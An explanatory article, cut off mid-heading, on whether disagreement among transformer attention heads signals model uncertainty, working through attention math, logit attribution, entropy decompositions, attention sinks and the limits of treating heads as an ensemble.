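# Attention-head disagreement and model uncertainty: what variance across heads does and does not indicate

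## What are attention heads, and what does model uncertainty mean?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a stack of layers, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. An attention head gives a weight to each token up to the current one, gathers information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the model's running state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with eight heads per layer. On the same input, the heads usually put their weight on different tokens, and their outputs can push the prediction in different directions. Head disagreement is the general name for this variation in attention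 patterns, outputs or effects on the scores of candidate tokens.

Disagreement among attention heads can look like a sign of doubt, as it would among doctors split over a diagnosis. In an early survey, *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019) speculated that the distribution of attention weights might measure a model's confidence on a given input. They were unsure which distributions would indicate confidence. They took near-uniform weights as a possible sign that the model had found nothing useful, but also guessed that high entropy, which means nearly the same thing, might go with success.

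In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe images. They measured how much each head's attention over the image differed from the average across all heads, and found that this divergence rose with the spread of the next-token probabilities. They concluded that inconsistency among heads is associated with lower confidence and accuracy. *SAKED* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparing two words in a model's output. The heads' visual activations were more consistent for "bus", which the image supported, than for "people", which it did not.

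These correlations were found in one family of models, and there is good reason not to generalise from them yet, because heads are supposed to differ. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head averages over positions, which blurs the information from each, and they found that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". A head that tracks the previous token and a head that tracks the subject of the sentence will spread their weight differently even when the model completes the sentence with near certainty. And when a model is uncertain, its answer may still be right. So there are three separate claims (the heads differ, the model is uncertain, the answer is wrong), and each needs its own evidence.

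### One token through one layer

Suppose the text so far is "Paris is in" and the model must predict the next token. For each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, which the layers update one after another. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In the 2017 model $d$ was 512, and in large models it can be in the tens of thousands.

Take one head and the last position, "in". The head multiplies the vector at "in" by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to produce a query, and multiplies the vectors at "Paris", "is" and "in" by another learned matrix $W_K$ to produce a key for each. The attention score of position $j$, as seen from position $i$, is the dot product of query and key, scaled down by the square root of their length $d_h$:

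$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\,(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad j \le i$$

The condition $j \le i$ keeps the model from reading ahead. A softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose $d_h = 64$ and the dot products are 24, 8 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h} = 8$ gives scores of 3, 1 and 0, which the softmax converts to weights of 0.844 for "Paris", 0.114 for "is" and 0.042 for "in". Without the scaling, "Paris" would get almost all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which makes training difficult.

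The weights settle only where the head reads. What it passes on depends on two further matrices. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a value vector from each position, the weights mix the value vectors, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the mixture back to a vector of length $d$:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O$$

This vector is the head's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that two parts of the computation are separable: which tokens a head reads from, and what it takes from them and writes elsewhere. Two heads can therefore both attend to "Paris" and write quite different vectors, or read different tokens and write similar ones. Disagreement in attention patterns and disagreement in outputs are different quantities, so a study of one does not automatically cover the other.

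The layer then adds the outputs of all its $H$ heads to the residual stream:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{h}$$

The original description has the layer join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this amounts to the same sum. A feed-forward network, which processes each position on its own, reads the updated vector and adds an output too, and the next layer starts from there. (Modern models also normalise the vector before each of these steps, which the formulas leave out.)

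A layer adds up its heads' outputs without comparing them, and no head receives the output of another head in the same layer. Different outputs also need not conflict. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily write to parts of the residual stream that do not overlap.

### From the residual stream to a probability

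After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the final position. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score $z_v$ per candidate token $v$, and a final softmax converts them into probabilities:

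$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum with one term for each head, each feed-forward network and the original token vector. A head's term is its logit contribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition in full. The decomposition is exact only if one treats the divisor in the final normalisation as a fixed number, because that divisor depends on the whole vector. A logit contribution also captures only a head's direct effect, although later layers also use the head's output.

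Attention heads can disagree more without making the model's prediction less certain. Suppose that only two continuations are possible, "France" and "Europe", and that four heads alone determine the gap between their logits. If each head adds 1 to the gap in favour of "France", the gap is 4 and "France" has a probability of 0.982. If the heads instead contribute 5, −3, 4 and −2, two of them reduce the gap, but the total is still 4 and the probability is still 0.982.

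*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, makes the general point that the sum keeps the total update but discards how much each component contributed. No one can recover those contributions from the final probabilities. We also shouldn't expect every head to sharpen the prediction, an idea that *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes as naive. The arithmetic therefore allows any relation between the spread across heads and the model's uncertainty. Training may produce a consistent relation, but only experiments can establish that.

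### Uncertainty, confidence, calibration and correctness

The usual measure of output uncertainty is predictive entropy, the spread of the probability distribution over the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Uncertainty is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same share. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its own prediction. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) similarly defines uncertainty as the dispersion over possible answers and confidence as the chance that one specific answer is right. Many papers use the two words interchangeably. Confidence does tend to rise as uncertainty falls, since a distribution with one very probable token has little probability left to spread over the others.

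Correctness is different because it depends on the world. In the invented example below, each city name is one token and entropies use natural logarithms, so the maximum entropy for three options is 1.10.

| Question | Model's probabilities | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 0.90, Canberra 0.08, Melbourne 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.38 | No |
| Capital of Myanmar | Naypyidaw 0.40, Yangon 0.35, Mandalay 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.08 | Yes |

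Someone who trusted the lower-entropy answer would pick the wrong one. But neither row alone shows that anything is wrong with the model's probabilities. Calibration, the agreement between confidence and the frequency of correct answers, is a property of a set of answers. If a model is right on 90 of every 100 answers to which it gives a probability of 0.90, it is well calibrated at that level, and Sydney may be one of the ten wrong answers. The common summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

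Both rows have counterparts in practice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on research-style questions and asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) were rated 80 or above. A provisional rescoring reclassified some of the errors and lowered that share to about half, so the exact figure is uncertain, but confident errors were common under both scorings. Stated confidence is also a different quantity from token probability.

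A case of the opposite kind appears in 

*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered a question about how to bring on a sneeze, but hedged with phrases such as "I think". A confidence score based on the answer's wording was low, while one based on how consistently the model repeated the answer was high.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear separation between models' confidence in their correct answers and in their incorrect ones. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model.

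### Missing knowledge and ambiguous input

A flat distribution can have more than one cause. If a prompt asks for the birthplace of an obscure novelist, a single answer exists, but the model may not have learned it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. If the prompt is "She walked to the bank and", the input leaves open whether money or a river comes next, and more training would not resolve that. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Predictive entropy can be equally high in both cases.

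Bayesian statistics offers a way to separate the two. It treats the model's parameters $\theta$ as uncertain and splits the total entropy of an output $y$ for an input $x$:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The first term is the average entropy across plausible versions of the model and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the mutual information between output and parameters, grows when the versions make different predictions, and stands for epistemic uncertainty. The difficulty is that a language model normally comes with one set of parameters, and approximating a distribution over billions of them is rarely feasible. (Whether the heads of one model could stand in for several models is a question about ensembles.)

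The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Liang and colleagues give the example of two classes that overlap on one measured feature. The overlap looks irreducible until someone measures a second feature that separates them. In language, different tokens can have the same meaning, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", so a model can have high predictive entropy over the wording of an answer and no uncertainty about its content.

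### How researchers test the link

Uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so most studies test how well an uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard metric is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and two incorrect ones have 0.6 and 0.1. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

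AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so halving every confidence in the example would leave it at 0.75 but change the calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 0.7 as its confidence on every question has no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 synthetic questions. Disagreement across ten repeated answers, the entropy of those answers and the model's stated confidence each had a weak AUROC of about 0.62.

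Researchers use two tools to connect such scores to the inside of the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal values to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct. Liang and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, using trivia questions. Features drawn from the meanings of sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.871, and adding token probabilities, internal states and attention features raised it to 0.910. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) states that its probe on attention weights gives a predictive signal and not a causal account, and the probe selects different heads for different datasets. The "uncertainty quantification heads" in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*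 (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) are also predictive. They are add-on modules trained on top of a frozen model, not attention heads.

Ablation goes further by removing or replacing a head's output to see what changes. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the model a prompt whose worked examples have shuffled labels, replaces one head's activation with its average over correctly labelled prompts, and records the change in the probability of the right answer. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) studies cases in which a model abandons a correct answer after a follow-up question. It looks for attention heads whose activity correlates with the switch, then masks them to see whether the model still changes its answer.

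## How can disagreement between heads be measured?

Heads can differ in which positions they attend to, what they add to the residual stream, and how much they raise or lower a candidate token's score. Researchers measure each of these separately, and on the same input one measure can be at its maximum while another is at zero.

### Divergence between attention patterns

Take one layer and one position in the text. The attention pattern of head $h$ is a list of weights $a^h_j$ over the tokens $j$, and the average pattern of the layer's $H$ heads is

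$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^h_j$$

A common way to compare two such lists is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the lists are identical and grows when the first puts weight where the second has little:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Between-head divergence is the mean KL divergence of the heads from their average:

$$D = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}(a^h \,\|\, \bar a)$$

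With two heads, $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) defines it this way for each word and averages over the words of a text. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) applies it to every pair of heads in BERT, an early language model, and reports that heads in the same layer often have fairly similar patterns. $D$ is zero when all heads share one pattern, and reaches its maximum of $\log H$ when no two heads attend to any token in common. For two heads, the maximum is 0.693, using natural logarithms.

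Within-head entropy involves no comparison between heads. It measures how widely a single head spreads its attention:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(a^h) = -\sum_j a^h_j \log a^h_j$$

The terms used in this area can mislead. *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (Kim, Besacier and colleagues, 2021) scores heads by "variance" and "confidence", but computes both within a single head. Variance is the spread of the head's attention around its average position in the sentence, and confidence is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over tokens. Neither score measures disagreement between heads or the model's confidence in its output.

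### Why the averaged map cannot show disagreement

An exact identity links the two quantities. Write out the logarithm in the KL divergence of one head from the average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(a^h \,\|\, \bar a) = \sum_j a^h_j \log a^h_j \;-\; \sum_j a^h_j \log \bar a_j$$

The first sum is $-\mathrm{Ent}(a^h)$. Now average both sides over the heads. In the second sum only $a^h_j$ varies from head to head, and its average is $\bar a_j$, so the whole second term becomes $-\sum_j \bar a_j \log \bar a_j$, which is the entropy of the average pattern. Rearranging gives

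$$\mathrm{Ent}(\bar a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Ent}(a^h) + D$$

The entropy of the head-averaged pattern is the mean within-head entropy plus the between-head divergence, so a large value can come from either term. The table gives an example with two heads and two tokens.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Average pattern | Mean within-head entropy | Between-head divergence | Entropy of the average |
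|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

In the top row, each head puts all its attention on a different token, so the heads disagree as much as possible. In the bottom row, both heads spread their attention evenly and agree completely. The averaged map is the same in every row, so no measure computed from it can show whether the heads disagree. The vision-language study by Li and colleagues uses both the entropy of the averaged map and the divergence between heads, but only the divergence isolates disagreement.

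### The first token and the length of the text

Trained language models often put most of their attention on a single token, usually the first one, whatever it is. This token is called an attention sink. An analyst can keep the sink in the attention pattern, or drop it and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) shows that this choice, which papers rarely report, can reverse a conclusion.

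Their example has three heads and three tokens, with the sink listed first. Head P has the attention pattern (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), head Q has (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) and head R has (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). With the sink included, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.032 between P and Q and 0.019 between P and R, so R appears closer to P than Q does. Without the sink, the divergence is zero between P and Q and 0.193 between P and R, because P and Q both divide their remaining attention four to one, while R divides it one to four. In ten pretrained models, removing the sink changed which of two heads was closer to a third in 17% to 47% of comparisons, depending on the model and the measure. A rate of 50% would mean that the result with the sink did not help predict the result without it.

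The formula for $D$ explains why the sink matters so much. If every head gives it the same share $s$, that token adds nothing to the divergence, and the rest counts only in proportion to its weight:

$$D = (1-s)\,D_{\text{rest}}$$

For P and R, this is 0.1 × 0.193 = 0.019. If the sink's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the heads divide the remainder as before, the measured divergence drops to a fifth. The divergence is also limited when the heads give the sink unequal shares. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that when two heads each give the sink a share of at least $s_0$, and $s_0$ is above one half, their divergence stays below $(1-s_0)\log 2$. For $s_0 = 0.8$, this limit is 0.139. The average sink share in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, was 0.84.

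Within-head entropy has the same problem. In the ten models, the full entropy and the entropy without the sink changed in opposite directions in between 9% and 47% of steps from one layer to the next. Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting the sink's share and the entropy of the rest separately. They also repeated the clustering of heads from *What Does BERT Look At?* and found that the groups obtained with and without the sink matched little better than chance.

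Dropping the sink isn't always better, though. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads whose patterns most closely resembled another head's, and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to about 2,094 when they included the sink in comparing the patterns, and to about 70 when they left it out. In GPT-2, it rose from 44 to 75 with the sink included and to 106 without it.

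Both measures also depend on length, since every new token makes the attention pattern longer. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of 2.30 over 10 tokens and 6.91 over 1,000. Between-head divergence cannot exceed the entropy of the average pattern, so over $n$ tokens it is limited by $\log n$ as well as $\log H$. For 32 heads, the limit is 2.30 at the tenth token and 3.47 from the thirty-second onwards. Either measure can therefore rise during an answer even if the model's uncertainty does not change. Comparing inputs at the same position, or over a fixed set of tokens, removes some of this effect.

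An early disagreement score shows how badly length can distort the result. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, introduced several such scores as training penalties for translation models. To compare the positions that two heads attend to, they multiply the heads' attention matrices cell by cell and add up the cells, then average this sum over pairs of heads. The score is $e$ to the power of minus that average, so values near 1 should indicate disagreement. Their ordinary model scored 0.007, and they concluded that almost all its heads attend to the same positions.

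The conclusion does not follow, because the sum grows with sentence length and the average includes each head's overlap with itself. Suppose eight heads each put all their weight on a different token in every row of a 40-token sentence. Each head's overlap with itself is 40 and all other overlaps are zero, so the average is 5 and the score is $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. Eight heads that all spread their attention evenly have identical patterns, yet they score $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Sharply focused heads that disagree completely can therefore get a score that suggests agreement.

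### Similarity of output vectors

The usual comparison of what two heads write is the cosine of the angle between their output vectors:

$$\cos(o^g, o^h) = \frac{o^g \cdot o^h}{\|o^g\|\,\|o^h\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two heads' outputs is 1 when the outputs point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Averaging it over all pairs of different heads gives one number for a layer. Only a negative cosine means that two outputs partly cancel. The cosine ignores length, so a head with almost no output counts as much as one whose output is much larger than the others. The mean squared distance of the outputs from their average takes length into account, but a few large outputs can determine the result.

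Head outputs are comparable only after the output matrix $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream. Before that, each head works in its own coordinates. Rotating one head's value vectors and undoing the rotation in $W_O$ would leave the model's computation unchanged, but it would change the cosine between that head's output and the others' when measured before $W_O$.

Li, Tu and colleagues compared the vectors before this step. Their ordinary model had an output disagreement of 0.881 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and they inferred that heads differ mainly in what they represent. But this average too includes each head paired with itself, which always has a cosine of 1, so eight perpendicular outputs would score $e^{-1/8}$, or 0.882. The measured outputs were almost exactly perpendicular on average, as one would also expect of vectors in unrelated coordinate systems.

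Attention patterns are a poor substitute for outputs when measuring disagreement. A head's output also depends on its value and output matrices, so heads with similar patterns can have opposite effects. *Copy Suppression* describes a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to an earlier word the model is about to repeat and lowers that word's logit, and contrasts it with copying heads, which attend to the same word and raise its logit.

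Heads can also attend to different tokens and produce the same output. Suppose two heads have the same value and output matrices, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2 along the only direction in which these heads write. If one head puts all its weight on the middle token, its output is 1. If the other splits its weight equally between the outer tokens, its output is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2, which is also 1. The outputs are identical even though the between-head divergence is 0.693, the maximum for two heads. Similarly, two heads may attend to separate mentions of the same name and extract the same information from each.

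In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove a general version for a single head. The head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which span at most $d_h$ dimensions. When the text has $n > d_h + 1$ tokens, some changes to the attention weights cancel out in the sum, so infinitely many attention patterns give the same output, except in extreme cases such as a head with all its weight on one token. The changes that cancel out have at least $n - d_h - 1$ independent directions, which is 3,967 for a head with 128 dimensions attending to 4,096 tokens.

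Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof considers only the second half of the computation. A head must also produce its weights from queries and keys of limited size, which rules out many of the alternative patterns. They conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof implies, though still not always unique. Brunner and colleagues also propose removing the part of a pattern that has no effect on the output. When they did this in BERT, a large peak of attention on a separator token in the middle layers disappeared, and what remained correlated less with the full pattern as texts grew longer. Some of the differences between heads' patterns may likewise have no effect on the model.

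### Logit contributions

The most direct link to the prediction comes from projecting each head's output onto the candidate tokens. Let $u_v$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for token $v$, and let $\sigma$ be the divisor that the final normalisation used on this input. Ignoring constant terms and folding the learned scale into $u_v$, the logit contribution of head $h$ is

$$c^h_v = \frac{o^h \cdot u_v}{\sigma}$$

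Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. It can also measure the contribution of a single source token, which is the token's attention weight multiplied by what the head would add to the logit if it attended only to that token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this method to separate the influence of different parts of a prompt.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use this product to find heads that retrieve answers from long texts. In their example, the model must infer the answer "Yuki" from a passage about the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 and adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3.

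To test whether the difference matters, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with averages. A score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to zero. It fell only to 0.292 when they chose the heads with an older method that looks for attention to a copied answer word, and to 0.148 in a fairer control that used their own scoring procedure with attention weights alone. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling 20 or more heads did more damage when the heads were chosen by the attention-only control. A head's output usually provides information that its attention weights don't, but logit contributions are not always the better guide to its importance.

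A raw contribution can also mislead because, as Liang and colleagues note, the softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits. If a head raises every logit by 10, its contributions look large and the probabilities stay the same. It is safer to measure how much each head adds to the gap between two candidates A and B, or to subtract the mean logit, as *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) does in a study of DeepMind's model Chinchilla. For a gap, each head's contribution and the variance across heads are

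$$g^h = c^h_A - c^h_B, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(g) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(g^h - \bar g\big)^2$$

where $\bar g$ is the average contribution. For a whole model, $H$ counts the heads in all layers.

### What direct logit attribution leaves out

Holding the divisor $\sigma$ fixed introduces an error, as a simplified two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and the token's unembedding vector is (0, 1), so the token's logit is 0.8. A head that contributed (3, 0) to the final vector has an attributed contribution of zero, because (3, 0) has no component in the token's direction. But without the head, the vector would be (0, 4), its length would be 4, and the logit would be 1. The head therefore lowered the logit by 0.2 by making the vector longer.

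Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this error. They subtracted each head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalisation and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the attributed contribution. In GPT-2 Small, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average true direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. After they removed the normalisation layers by fine-tuning, the discrepancy was zero. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), results from a method that avoids the problem differed from the original results only in magnitude. This supports conclusions about the direction of a component's effect, but not about variance across heads, which depends on magnitude.

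Measuring a head's direct contribution also misses its indirect effect through later layers, so a head with a direct contribution of zero can still be essential to the answer. A learned linear correction can account for part of this effect, but Gema and colleagues point out that no linear method captures the non-linear steps in the feed-forward networks.

The variance of logit contributions across heads describes the spread of their direct effects and may miss much of what the heads do. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* reports that total effect followed direct effect "only somewhat" among the 45 components in Chinchilla with the largest direct effects. The researchers measured total effects by activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another run. The top two components by direct effect had much smaller total effects. Gema and colleagues found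 that the ten heads with the highest logit-contribution scores included only two of the ten highest by patching in Qwen3-8B, and three of ten in Gemma-3-12B. Patching one head at a time also has a weakness, since other heads may compensate for the change.

### Variance does not determine confidence

Even a perfect measurement of direct effects would not reveal how sure the model is. Return to the four heads that alone determine the gap between "France" and "Europe". With "France" as token A, its probability is

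$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g^1 + g^2 + g^3 + g^4)}}$$

Only the sum of the contributions enters this formula.

| Contributions to the gap | Sum | Variance | Probability of A | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.090 |
| 5, −3, 4, −2 | 4 | 12.5 | 0.982 | 0.090 |
| 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The first two rows repeat the earlier example and add the variances. The third row's variance is less than a thousandth of the second's, but in the third row the model is as uncertain as it can be between two tokens. Anyone who used variance to measure uncertainty would rank these two rows in the wrong order.

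For any set of head contributions, adding an amount $t$ to one and subtracting it from another leaves the probability unchanged, while the variance can grow without limit. A variance of zero does not determine the probability either. Four contributions of 0 give a probability of 0.5, and four contributions of 1 give 0.982. The argument also holds with more candidate tokens, because each logit is still a sum.

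Contributions can vary widely across heads even when no head opposes another. For example, the contributions 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a variance of 3, although only one head contributes and none of the values is negative. Detecting opposition requires checking the signs of the contributions as well as their spread.

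## Can the heads be treated as an ensemble of predictors?

An ensemble is a set of models that each answer the same question, and the variance of their answers is an established measure of uncertainty. Attention heads also run side by side and vary, but in an ordinary run of the model they don't meet the conditions that make variance a valid measure of uncertainty. Researchers can meet most of these conditions by switching off heads at random and comparing the altered models' predictions, but this measures the spread between those predictions rather than between heads.

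### Why disagreement in an ensemble measures uncertainty

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several copies of a neural network, five by default, on the same data. The copies differ only in their random starting weights and in the order of the training examples. For a new input, copy $m$ gives a probability $p_m(y)$ to each answer $y$, and the ensemble's prediction $\bar p$ is the average over the $M$ copies. The entropy of that prediction has two parts:

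$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

This is the Bayesian decomposition in practice, with the copies standing in for plausible versions of the model. The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the copies' average divergence from $\bar p$, estimates the mutual information used to measure epistemic uncertainty. The same identity splits the entropy of a head-averaged attention pattern into within-head entropy and between-head divergence. The identity holds for any set of probability distributions, so what the two parts mean depends on what the distributions describe.

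In an ensemble of two, if both members give "money" and "river" a probability of 0.5 each after "She walked to the bank and", the total entropy is 0.693 and the disagreement is zero. If one member gives 0.99 to Lyon as the birthplace of an obscure novelist and the other gives 0.99 to Lille, the total is again 0.693, but disagreement accounts for 0.637 of it. Smith and Gal (2018) draw the same contrast for image classifiers in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, where an ambiguous image has high predictive entropy but low mutual information.

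Disagreement can indicate missing knowledge because training leads copies with different starting weights to similar predictions on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the copies can diverge, since functions that fit the training data equally well can still give different predictions there. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on images of letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that don't resemble digits.

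Training many networks takes a lot of compute. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposes a method that takes less, Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this after training, running the same input several times and comparing the predictions. In an appendix, Gal and Ghahramani show that a network with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a known Bayesian model, so each run can count as a draw from a distribution over models. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this interpretation when the dropout rate hasn't been tuned on the training data, because a sensible Bayesian posterior must depend on the data. They find it more plausible that dropout is an ensemble whose members share weights. When they tested networks trained on digits with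 images of letters, dropout still confidently labeled some letters as digits, while the entropy of the deep ensemble rose much faster as they added members.

The link to variance comes from an approximation. If $\log p$ is replaced by $p - 1$, the first step of its Taylor expansion around 1, the entropy of a distribution becomes $1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$, and the disagreement term reduces to

$$\sum_y \mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_m(y)\big]$$

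This is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the answers. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses such a variance score to detect manipulated inputs. Variance across predictors is therefore clearly connected to uncertainty, but it is calculated from complete predictions.

Neither part of the total entropy can be negative, so disagreement can never exceed the total. As Smith and Gal point out, a model with low predictive entropy must also have low mutual information, which means the members of an ensemble cannot disagree much when their averaged prediction is confident. This limit does not apply to attention heads, which can differ widely even when the model's prediction is confident.

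### Where the analogy breaks down

Every member of an ensemble predicts the target, whereas between-head divergence only measures how much the heads' attention patterns differ. If one head attends to "Paris" and another to "is", they are not predicting different next words. A head's logit contributions do concern candidate answers, but each is only one term in a candidate's score. Training applies the loss to the model's final prediction and does not require any single head to predict correctly. Many heads in early layers only supply information that later layers use.

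(The word "head" can confuse matters here. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention "implicit ensembles" with multiple heads, but those heads are output branches of a shared network, and each makes a complete prediction.)

Heads also combine differently from ensemble members, because a transformer adds their logit contributions instead of averaging probabilities. In the earlier example, four heads alone determine the gap between "France" and "Europe". An analyst could convert each head's contribution into a separate probability, as if the head were a member of an ensemble.

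| Contributions to the gap | Model's probability of "France" | Model's predictive entropy | Average of the heads' own probabilities | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 5, −3, 4, −2 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0.535 | 0.519 |

In the first row the heads agree perfectly, but their average is much less confident than the model because the model adds up their four small contributions. In the second row the disagreement term is almost six times the model's predictive entropy. This could not occur in a real ensemble, and it occurs here because the model does not predict the averaged probability of 0.535.

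Joint training is another obstacle. The copies in a deep ensemble are trained separately, so each has to solve the whole task. The heads of a transformer share one loss, and the gradient for each head depends on what the others already contribute, so a head can specialise in something that would be useless alone.

For the same reason, heads are not interchangeable. Any member of an ensemble can answer the question on its own, and leaving one out only makes the average a little noisier. In the image-classification tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, going from eight networks to seven raised the error rate from 18.77% to 18.86%. By contrast, Gema and colleagues ruined Qwen3-8B's retrieval by disabling 50 well-chosen heads.

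Finally, epistemic uncertainty concerns which model the data support, and all the heads of a trained transformer belong to one model. Five trained transformers may all complete a sentence in the same way with near certainty, even if the heads inside each of them differ widely. More training data should bring the five transformers' predictions closer together where they differ, but there is no reason to expect it to do the same for the heads of one transformer.

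### Training heads to differ

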